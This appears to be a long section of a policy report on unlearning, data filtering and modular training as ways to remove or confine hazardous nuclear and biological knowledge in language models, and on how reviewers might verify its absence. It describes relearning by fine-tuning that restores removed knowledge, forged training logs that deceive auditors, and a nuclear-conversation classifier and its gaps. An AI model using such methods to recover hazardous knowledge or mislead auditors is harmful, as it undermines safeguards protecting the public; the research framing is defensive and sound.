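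*Forgetting That Sticks*, published in May 2026, describes MANSU, a method designed to survive compression. Sadhu and colleagues first trace the circuit, the set of connected parts of the network that contributes most to the hazardous answers. They change only about 3% of the weights, all within that circuit, and enlarge any change too small to survive rounding. On Llama 3.1 8B, compression then lowered the biology score by another four points instead of raising it. The MMLU score stayed within three points of the original, slightly outside the two-point limit they had set.

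The method guarantees only that each changed weight still differs from the original after rounding, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not prevent later training from restoring the knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues also tried their method on a randomly chosen circuit of the same size. At the same level of forgetting, the traced circuit had changed more internally than the random one. Editing the random circuit still produced that much forgetting, which fits the earlier finding that the location of a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

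Jin and colleagues instead try to put the hazardous knowledge in a known location. Their method, REX, applies to models whose layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component that sends each word to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains the model to route hazardous text to them. An engineer then deletes the new experts, which is the closest unlearning has come to deleting a file from a weapons code.

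The separation is incomplete, though. In Qwen3.5, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 83.2% to 62.9%, because much of the knowledge remained in the rest of the network. A round of RMU then lowered the score to 32.4%. Restoring the deleted experts to this cleaned model raised it to 80.8%, so the experts also held a great deal of the knowledge.

The table shows biology scores before and after the same ordinary fine-tuning.

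| WMDP biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU, then fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| REX | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

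Jin and colleagues emphasise the second-to-last row, in which the developer fine-tunes the full model and deletes the experts just before release. The new experts absorb much of the knowledge that returns during fine-tuning, so deleting them removes it. Somebody who downloads the released model and fine-tunes it doesn't have those experts, so the last row is a better guide to what would happen in that case. REX still did better than RMU there, but about half to two-thirds of the lost accuracy came back, depending on the model. The comparison did not include RepSelect, and nobody has yet shown whether it or REX would last longer under the same training.

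REX also removed more benign biology knowledge. On Qwen3.5, MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but 57–75% of the loss. On Intern-S2, the REX model scored 68.2% in those subjects. A version given only the RMU clean-up scored 85.8%, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of its hazardous biology knowledge, bringing its score there back to 81.0%.

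The pattern is similar on Gemma 4, where RMU harmed the neighbouring subjects as much as REX did, and its removal of hazardous knowledge lasted better than on the other two models. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and RepSelect's results suggest that more selective changes might avoid some of the loss. Still, a model could plausibly rebuild specialised knowledge more easily when its knowledge of the surrounding subject is intact.

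A laboratory could avoid imposing the loss of benign skill on everyone by keeping two versions of the model. Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers give the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved specialists, and REX produces both from a single training run. The ordinary users' model would still be weaker in the subjects closest to the removed material.

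## Can a reviewer confirm that a model does not hold the knowledge?

No existing method can show that a set of weights lacks a particular piece of knowledge. If a model outputs a secret, the reviewer knows the weights contain it, but if it doesn't, the reviewer has to judge how thoroughly the testers looked and whether somebody else might look harder later.

### Three different findings

An evaluator who calls a model safe may have found only that its answers to ordinary questions don't reveal the secret. A more careful evaluator may have had skilled testers try to extract the secret and fail. The claim that the weights do not contain the secret at all is much stronger than either of these findings.

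Suppose a company's model has learned the firm's unpublished profit, and engineers train it to decline questions about profits. A tester may still be able to work out the figure by asking for the tax bill and the tax rate. If the engineers block that route too, the tester may give up, but someone with a copy of the weights could train away the refusals and get the figure.

Under the regulation, matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information, and a model's refusal to answer hides the information without removing it. How this wording applies to weights is unsettled, but a secret that further training could recover is similar to deleted text that leaves traces in a word-processor file, which keep the file classified.

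Declassification would let anyone keep, query and retrain the weights, and officials could not recall the copies. A reviewer would therefore need evidence close to proof that the knowledge is absent.

To confirm that a model does not hold the knowledge, a reviewer first needs a definition of absence. Deeb and Roger's strict definition is that nothing in the weights depends on the fact, but a capable model might still be able to derive the fact from ordinary physics. A more practical standard might be that having the weights makes the secret no easier to obtain. Under either definition, the reviewer has to show that something is missing from weights that nobody can read.

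### The same weights from different data

A laboratory might try to avoid searching the weights by proving that the model never learned from the secret documents. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem in privacy law, where a company has to convince an auditor that it has removed a customer's record from a model. The paper argues that the company cannot prove this by showing that training without the record could have produced its weights, because training with the record can produce the same weights.

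Training software adjusts a model's weights by taking a batch of examples, calculating an adjustment for each one, and applying the average. In a batch of 1,000 images, a single image has little effect on that average. Two large batches drawn at random from the same source usually produce nearly the same adjustment, much as two large polls of the same public give nearly the same result.

The mathematics makes this precise. If the adjustments for single examples have variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b. The probability that this average lies at least ε away from its expected value is then at most

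σ²/(bε²)

A batch ten times as large cuts this limit to a tenth. With large enough batches, a dishonest company can very probably find a batch without the customer's record that produces almost the same adjustment as the batch with it. The company then writes the substitute into its training log in place of the real batch, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. The weights haven't changed, but the log now describes a training run that never used the record.

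An auditor who reruns the logged steps has to allow for small discrepancies, because different computers round numbers differently, and a forger only has to stay within that allowance. In tests on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, substitute batches of 1,000 images reproduced the logged weights to within about one part in a million, measured as a distance between the two sets of weights. When the substitutes came from a pool of only 1,000 images, the discrepancy was still below 0.0001. The researchers describe these as initial results and accept that a stricter check might catch their forgeries.

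One paper concludes that neither the final weights nor a log of every training step can show whether a model was trained on a given record. An auditor has to examine the training process itself, perhaps with methods that prove a computer ran a particular program on particular data.

This result concerns where the weights came from, not what the model knows. A network trained without one picture of a seven still recognises sevens, because its training data included thousands of others. Likewise, a laboratory could truthfully say it left a classified report out of training, and the model might still have learned the report's main finding from another document.

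The proof also assumes that the substitute examples come from the same source as the originals, so it gives no reason to think that gardening articles could replace weapons reports. If an unclassified collection did produce exactly the same weights, the model would have the same knowledge, and a classification officer would have to treat it the same way.

The argument also has less force in a weapons laboratory than in privacy law. Thudi and colleagues assume that the company training the model wants to deceive the auditor, who sees only the log afterwards. A classification officer could watch the training as it happens. But even an honest record of unclassified training wouldn't prove the knowledge is absent, because a model can infer facts that none of its documents state, as in the experiment with hidden cities.

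### Comparison with a model that never saw the documents

Another approach is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted documents. If the two behave alike, the documents have left no visible effect. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the difference between an unlearned model θᵤ and a retrained model θᵣ by their predictions on m test inputs:

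d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖²

The unlearned model achieves "retrain equivalence" if d is no larger than a small limit chosen in advance.

Yu and colleagues show that methods using only the forget set cannot reliably produce a model close to one retrained without that data. Developers train models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the weights, but these methods treat every model the same way regardless of its history. If two models learned the same material in different orders, they begin unlearning with slightly different weights, and gradient ascent makes the difference grow. For example, if two weights differ by 0.1 and each step increases the gap by 10%, the gap is nearly 12 after 50 steps. For a simple linear model with more weights than it needs, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between the two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially,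 so at most one of them can stay close to the retrained model.

Language models are not linear, and engineers usually stop gradient ascent before it does that much damage, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets, varying only where in the order the safety examples came. These examples taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Then they tried to make the models unlearn them. All four versions should have ended up like the same retrained model, but they drifted apart within a few steps. The effect on school-level maths accuracy varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

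In most of these tests, forgetting was slowest when the safety examples came last. With gradient ascent on the eight-billion-weight Llama, the average log probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the safety examples came first and by 2.9 when they came last. A weapons laboratory would probably add its classified documents in a late stage, so they might be slow to remove. Deeb and Roger found some signs that fine-tuned facts are less likely to return after unlearning, but they measured how much returned, not how long removal took, so both results could be right. Technical facts may also behave differently from refusals, because refusing is more of a habit than a piece of knowledge.

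The impossibility result does not cover methods that also use a retain set, such as RMU and RepSelect, or methods that prepare a model for unlearning during its original training. The question is still open for these methods.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) tested comparisons of weights and of the scores that unlearning software tries to change, using a small digit-recognition network. Unlearned models with similar weights or the same forget loss could behave very differently from one another and from the retrained model. Only comparing the models' behaviour revealed this, and such a comparison covers only the inputs somebody has chosen to try.

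*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit. It proposes testing instead whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the removed information. An auditor could measure that, but the test covers only the model's outputs, which further training could change.

A laboratory that used classified documents only for fine-tuning would find it easier than most developers to check whether unlearning had worked. It could fine-tune the original public model again without those documents, which may take only hours, and compare the result with the unlearned model. But with a clean model available, it would have little reason to release the unlearned one.

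### Why unlearning tests can mislead

Most evidence on whether knowledge has been removed from a model comes from asking the model sets of questions and trying to recover the removed answers. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that these evaluations use indirect measures and do not verify that the internal representations are gone. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also lists guaranteeing that a model has forgotten something as an unsolved problem.

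Some tests miss knowledge that a model still holds. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model trained to forget facts about an invented author. When asked which language the author writes in, the model gave a garbled answer that still included the key word, "English". Yet a score for how closely the wording matched the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, which looks like successful removal. Testing in one language can also mislead. Qiu and colleagues report that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, and can even strengthen harmful content in them.

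Tests can also err in the other direction, indicating knowledge that the unlearned model did not have. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the most demanding tests, which retrain an unlearned model a little to see whether the removed knowledge returns. In one case it cites, retraining an RMU model on five retain-set examples raised its score on hazardous biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, nearly the original 64.4%. The retraining may have taught the model something about the test, so the higher score does not prove that the knowledge had been there all along.

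Researchers tested whether multiple-choice questions can give away their own answers, using questions about 200 invented authors. They took a model released before the authors were invented, trained it on questions about some of them, and tested it on questions about the others. The model could not have known anything about the others, and the facts it had just learned should not have helped. Its accuracy on them still rose significantly, so the questions must have shared patterns that gave away some of the answers.

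This weakens some of the evidence that unlearning fails, but probably not most of it. Guessing from such patterns could hardly explain how a model writes out removed facts correctly. Deeb and Roger also tried to guard against the problem by choosing facts that nobody could work out from the others, although Feng and colleagues' invented authors had also seemed unrelated.

Testers can also supply information through a prompt. In one method, software searches for a string of 100 tokens that improves the model's answers when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, since each token is one of 32,000 possibilities. Specifying the right option for 55% of the test's roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

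To see whether this could happen, they trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test itself and used that copy to construct a string. Putting the string in front of the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original had never been through unlearning, so the string can't have reversed any. But the string may have helped the model use knowledge it already had, so the experiment does not prove that the string carried the answers.

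How testers read the model's answers made an even larger difference. With a string of this kind, one unlearned model scored 53.9% when testers took the letter, A to D, to which it assigned the highest probability, and 26.3% when they checked its written answers to the same questions. A reviewer would conclude that most of the knowledge had returned, or almost none of it, depending on which score they were shown.

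Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit how much information they give the model and report results for several answer formats. To test for memorised text, they recommend comparing the length of a passage with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a five-token prompt yields a 50-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the model. They say such a result strongly suggests that the information is present, but that failing to find a short prompt is inconclusive.

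The tests covered few unlearning methods and only academic question sets, so we can't tell from the results how often other evaluations go wrong. A false alarm may lead a classification reviewer to keep a harmless model locked away, whereas a missed secret may go out to the public.

### Looking for change inside the model

If a model's answers are unreliable evidence, an auditor might examine its internal activity instead. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found that a model can pass checks of its outputs even though its internal representations have not changed. They propose running the original and unlearned models on the same examples and comparing their activations.

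The check compares four things for each example: which units are active, how far the pattern of activity has moved, which other examples produce the most similar activity, and how well the example still fits with others of its kind. The auditor repeats this for examples the model was supposed to keep. If the forgotten examples have changed more than the kept ones, the difference is unlikely to come from a general shift in the model. At least two of the four measures must exceed what chance would produce.

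The main experiments used image classifiers, which sort photographs of objects or faces. On average, the check was right in 98.9% of tests on requests to remove a whole category and 94.9% of tests on requests to remove particular pictures. Knowledge in a language model is harder to define, because it can appear in many wordings and combine with other facts.

To use the check, an auditor would need the original model and the forget set. A weapons laboratory with good records would have both, but nobody could apply the check to knowledge that a model had inferred from documents no one had identified. A change in internal activity also doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. RMU disrupts activations, so it would probably produce a large change on this check, even though ordinary fine-tuning can restore much of the knowledge. An auditor could still use the check to catch a developer who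 had left the model's internal representations unchanged.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The public test most closely related to nuclear weapons examines conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) reported on the NNSA's tests of whether Anthropic's Claude would give out sensitive nuclear information. After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

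Anthropic tested the classifier on prompts it generated from examples the agency had supplied, and the agency confirmed that the results matched the intended labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. In this preliminary test, according to Anthropic, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

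These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries. If there were about 300 prompts, the classifier missed 11 or 12 of some 220 weapons queries and flagged none of about 80 harmless ones. Even if those 80 had been a random sample of harmless conversations, the actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. Because real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, even a small error rate on harmless conversations could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

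Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic was already using the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged some harmless conversations about Middle East news involving nuclear weapons. A second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

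These results are encouraging for a monitor, but the classifier only classifies the text that people and the model write, not the model's weights. It would give a conversation the same label whether the model stated a correct design value or made up a wrong one.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the classifier is needed. *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) reports on the project and the doubts about it. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of Khlaaf's argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a reasonable objection if the classifier is meant to protect facts found only in classified documents. It is less convincing for secrets that a model could work out from public material, and the classifier may also catch people seeking help with information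 that was never secret. The classifier's accuracy can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show what Claude knows.

### Tests that would themselves be secret

A complete test of a model's nuclear knowledge would need questions on every relevant topic in the classification guides. Its answer key would gather the most sensitive facts in the field in one place, so the test itself would be classified, probably at a high level.

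Leaving out the answer key wouldn't solve the problem, because a precise question can reveal which quantity matters or which two materials belong together. A large set of harmless questions could also become classified as a compilation. The scores are sensitive too, because an official who announces that a public model guessed a value correctly has confirmed the secret.

Anthropic and the NNSA avoided this by working from a list of signs that the agency wrote at a level it could share. The test prompts could therefore cover only what the list allowed, and it presumably left out the most sensitive details. The published accuracy is little evidence of how the classifier would perform on those. Outsiders can learn even less from the earlier tests of Claude itself because, as Firstpost reported, Anthropic did not disclose any findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and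 Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists chemical and biological evaluations in its contents but no nuclear ones.

Alternatively, reviewers can test the model in a classified setting. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to do this, with plans for tests on nuclear topics that could use Restricted Data. Cleared specialists could then ask exact questions and know whether the answers were right. But they couldn't publish the questions, so outside researchers couldn't check them for the kinds of mistakes that Feng and colleagues found in public tests. If the specialists retrained a copy of the model on classified answers, as in the relearning tests, they would have to protect or destroy that copy because it would have learned from Restricted Data, even if the original had not.

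A similar arrangement already exists for cybersecurity. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which sets up a test of models' hacking abilities in which both the test and the threshold are classified. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests separately, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

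The proposal would also suit tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, since the Energy Department writes the classification guides and would probably write and grade the test. A separate cleared team could find a badly worded question or an answer format that hides knowledge. But it could not make a finite test cover everything the model might know, and the public would still have to trust the team's result.

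### What a known error rate could justify

The Energy Department tolerates reasonable mistakes by human reviewers, and Congress lets agencies leave some low-risk records unread. Rejecting a model merely because a small chance of error remained would therefore be inconsistent, and a laboratory could reasonably ask officials what error rate they would accept.

If a model reveals none of the knowledge in n independent attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true disclosure rate is below about 3/n. This holds only if the attempts are a random sample of the questions people will ask.

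| Attempts with no disclosure | Upper limit on the disclosure rate | Disclosures this allows in a million similar questions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Automated testers could make 300,000 attempts fairly easily, though cleared experts could not read that many answers by hand. A random sample is the harder condition to meet, because a spy would not ask typical questions and would keep looking for ones that worked. A model could have a disclosure rate of one in a million for ordinary users and still reveal the secret every time to someone who had found the right prompt.

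A mistake in reviewing a report also exposes a more definite amount of information than a mistake in testing a model. If a reviewer misses a classified sentence, readers gain that sentence and whatever they can infer from it, but the report will never contain more. If tests miss a piece of knowledge in a model, they may also have missed a much larger body of knowledge that it belongs to, and users can keep asking for more of it.

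Testers could make a more useful claim by stating how hard they tried to extract the knowledge. For example, they could report that a cleared team with the weights, a month and a given amount of computing power failed to extract any secret on a list. This would cover attempts to retrain the model, which a count of questions does not. It would also give officials a rough idea of the time and computing power an adversary would need, though a better extraction method could make it out of date.

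Either kind of evidence could support letting a laboratory's staff use a model on a secure network, provided the laboratory monitored that use and reviewed anything they wanted to take out. The operator would know roughly how many questions people ask, could record the answers, and could withdraw the model after a disclosure. If the laboratory published the weights, it could do none of this, and anyone could retrain the weights into a model the testers had never examined.

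## Can training keep hazardous knowledge in one known part of a model, or out of it?

Developers can do much of this if they plan it before training. A reviewer can't find a secret in ordinary weights because ordinary training lets every document adjust almost all of them. A developer can instead leave sensitive documents out of training, steer what the model learns from them into reserved weights, or keep them outside the main model. Public experiments with these methods have gone fairly well, and they are the best reason to think the difficulty comes from the usual way of training and could be avoided by training differently. But the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and public substitutes for weapons data.

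### Leaving documents out

Data filtering means removing documents from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to keep out the kind of biology covered by WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Software then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept. The stricter filter removed all the others. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power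 used for training.

When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning this material more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

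O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many for someone who already has the equipment, but they expect good training data to be harder to get. That makes filtering more promising for Restricted Data, since an adversary who had the classified documents would have little need for the model. The experiment is limited because even the unfiltered model contained little hazardous knowledge. Its training stopped soon after it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed many of the guessable questions for their main tests, but they could not show how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

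*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence on how model size affects filtering. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve biology. Hiding individual medical words, or stopping the model from learning to predict them, harmed biology less than dropping whole documents did for the same loss of medical knowledge. With the medical words hidden, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents dropped, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

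These ratios compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. In similar experiments, Roland and colleagues found that larger models were still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than smaller ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which one version of filtering was ineffective for a larger model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

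### A corpus that people can read

Filtering lets a reviewer examine documents instead of weights. If two experts disagree about whether a passage belongs in the training set, they can compare it with the classification guide and record why they kept or removed it.

Reviewers could not read all the training data, because 550 billion tokens would take one person more than 13,000 working years at 250 words a minute. Software has to choose what a person sees, so most documents enter the training data unread. Agencies may similarly skip old records that are "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. For nuclear weapons, a precise list of search terms could itself be sensitive.

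The software also makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but then only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A laboratory might accept losing the harmless documents. The 2% of hazardous documents that the classifier misses are more worrying, because a model can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

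A larger model might also need a more accurate filter. Shilov and colleagues cite research on planted text that found the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Hazardous facts may not behave like planted text, but if they do, a filter with the same error rate would let through more hazardous documents from a larger corpus than it takes to influence the model.

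Even a perfect filter would not remove what a model can infer from the remaining text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, retrained a model without certain Wikipedia articles and asked about facts that had appeared only in those articles. For some of them, the model still rated the true answer as more likely than the false ones, presumably because of clues in related articles. This is a weak test, and most such facts are easier to guess than a design value. Still, the result is consistent with *Connecting the Dots*, which found that a model can piece together a fact no document states. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) concludes that in biology, a filter narrow enough to leave a model useful may also leave enough general science to work out the dangerous part.

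Users can also supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and placed a paper abstract containing the answer before each one. The filtered models did well on these questions. A safeguard added after training made it harder for models to use the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with further training. A user could also paste in several unclassified facts and get the classified conclusion.

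### Steering what a model learns

Filtering discards knowledge that approved users might need. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which lets a model learn from sensitive text but controls which weights change. In the simplest form, the training software multiplies each weight's usual adjustment by a mask:

change in weight w from example i = −η × mᵢ(w) × ∂Lᵢ/∂w

Here L is the prediction error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that error changes with the weight w, and η sets the step size. The mask m is 1 if the training example may change the weight and 0 if not. If sensitive examples can change only a reserved group of weights, an engineer can later set that group to zero.

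The method can work even when the labels are incomplete. In one model, Cloud and colleagues steered only the word "California" into a single position in the activations. After training, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also lined up with that position, an effect the researchers call absorption. Once the reserved part is good at a subject, it reduces the errors on unlabelled text about that subject, so the other weights have less to learn from that text.

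Their largest language-model test removed knowledge less cleanly. In a model with 700 million weights, they steered learning from 20 common words in virology and medicine, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first did more harm outside the target subject, raising prediction error by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on hazardous biology text. After a short repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, some of the hazardous knowledge was still missing, and the lasting harm to other text was modest. Error remained 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

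Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, improved the method in December 2025. Their version, selective gradient masking, treats training text in one of three ways:

- Text labelled sensitive changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
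- Unlabelled text changes all the weights in the usual way.

To measure leakage, they trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish to stand in for hazardous knowledge. In one run, they left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

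A filter that missed the same documents would leak 100% by this measure, so the improvement is large. But 965,000 tokens is still several books' worth of text, and a classification officer may worry about a single sentence. The measure averages over a whole language and can't show whether a particular fact leaked.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology, about 4% of the text, to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. At the same level of general skill, the model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well. Retraining it to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as after the broader filter, compared with 13 million after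 unlearning with RMU. Selective masking used about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general skill. The models were too small for a test like WMDP, so all these results measure how well they predicted text.

### A test with nuclear physics

In the largest test so far, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small groups of neurons, called modules, to each layer of a model. One module was trained on public nuclear physics papers from the Energy Department's research repository and arXiv. Others covered virology, cybersecurity and a rare programming language. The model had 800 million weights and was trained on about 40 million tokens for each special subject, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text.

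After a module was deleted, the model did about as well on that module's subject as a model that had never trained on it. It also resisted a small amount of retraining, about half a million tokens, nearly as well as a filtered model. One training run produced a set of models that would have taken five runs with filtering. Results were similar for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

When Roland and colleagues left half the text unlabelled, the model without its modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Much of what any model learns from a physics paper is general English and scientific style, so even the 60% figure doesn't necessarily mean that removal was poor. For the same reason, a reviewer can't use this measure to work out how many nuclear facts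 remain.

*Pristine Models* (2026) reports that removable modules isolate unsafe knowledge poorly when developers rely on training alone to separate it. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not used the method in its production models.

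A more basic problem for classification is that, in the 800-million-weight model, text on a special subject changed the general weights about half the time, as well as changing its own module every time. Roland and colleagues allowed this because it makes the model better at those subjects. With classified papers, the general weights would learn from Restricted Data directly, and deleting the module would leave those weights in place. Shilov and colleagues' rule blocks such changes for labelled text, but the general weights still train alongside the reserved ones on unlabelled text, so the secret documents can still influence them indirectly.

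Ghosal and colleagues separated knowledge by document in a model with a billion weights, trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article used the same 500 neurons, plus its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. When they switched off an article's selection, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also stated.

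Each article has its own combination of neurons, but about 75,000 articles share each neuron in the pool. Switching off an article's combination is enough while the developer runs the model. Before publishing the weights, however, the developer would have to set those neurons to zero permanently, and doing that for 100 unrelated articles would erase about 70% of the pool. A laboratory would do better to give all its classified documents the same combination, which the method allows.

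### Keeping classified material outside the main model

A searchable store of documents avoids these problems because a reviewer can correct or withdraw a document without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining such a store with filtering, so that a model trained without material on a sensitive subject could retrieve it from a restricted database, for trusted users only. Their test with abstracts shows that such a model can use information supplied to it.

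However, they designed those questions to be trivial for anyone who has the abstract. Drawing a conclusion from thousands of technical reports is much harder, and a store supplies only a few passages at a time. A store also does not help the three nuclear laboratories with documents they may not share. Anything the model writes from classified passages needs its own review.

Add-on weights are a compromise between a store and ordinary fine-tuning. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The engineer freezes a block of weights W and trains two narrow blocks, B and A, so that the model computes with

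W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the add-on contains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly.

Roland and colleagues trained such add-ons on top of a frozen model that had seen only the general text. The add-ons performed about as well as the built-in modules, but the small amount of special text favored them, and they may not have room for much larger collections. When all four were attached at once, the model got worse at every subject, whereas the built-in modules worked together without loss. That matters if a laboratory makes one add-on for each group of cleared readers, because somebody cleared for two groups would need both.

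Unlike other forms of training, training with a frozen base lets anyone confirm, by comparing two files, that every number in the base is the same as before classified training began. The classified documents therefore can't have affected the base. It is still just as hard to tell whether the base contains something sensitive from its own training.

The add-on can be marked, stored and destroyed as one file. A cautious laboratory could give it the highest classification level and category found among its training documents, as with the archives in the Wen Ho Lee case. The laboratory could not then release the harmless part, because the add-on's weights are as unreadable as any others. Even if most of the training documents were unclassified, what the model learned from them would be restricted too. Training the add-on on a narrower set of documents would reduce that loss.

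The table compares these approaches with what makes a weapons code reviewable.

| Approach | Can a specialist read the sensitive part? | Can someone remove it whole? | Is the rest still useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Yes, before training | Apart from missed documents and inferences | Yes, with possible gaps in nearby subjects |
| Reserved weights | Only the documents behind it | Mostly, with some leakage | Yes, at a small cost |
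| Searchable store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add-on weights | Only the documents behind it | Yes, if the base stayed frozen | Yes |

A specialist can also match a document in a store or training set to a topic in a classification guide, but nobody can do this for a weight inside a module. A reviewer would therefore have to rely on records of which documents the module was trained on.

### Models that have already been trained

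None of these methods works on a model that has already learned from mixed data. Filtering and reserved weights require training from the start, which few laboratories can afford for a large model. Laboratories that build on another developer's weights must rely on that developer's filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues found that companies reporting such filters had not said precisely what the filters removed.

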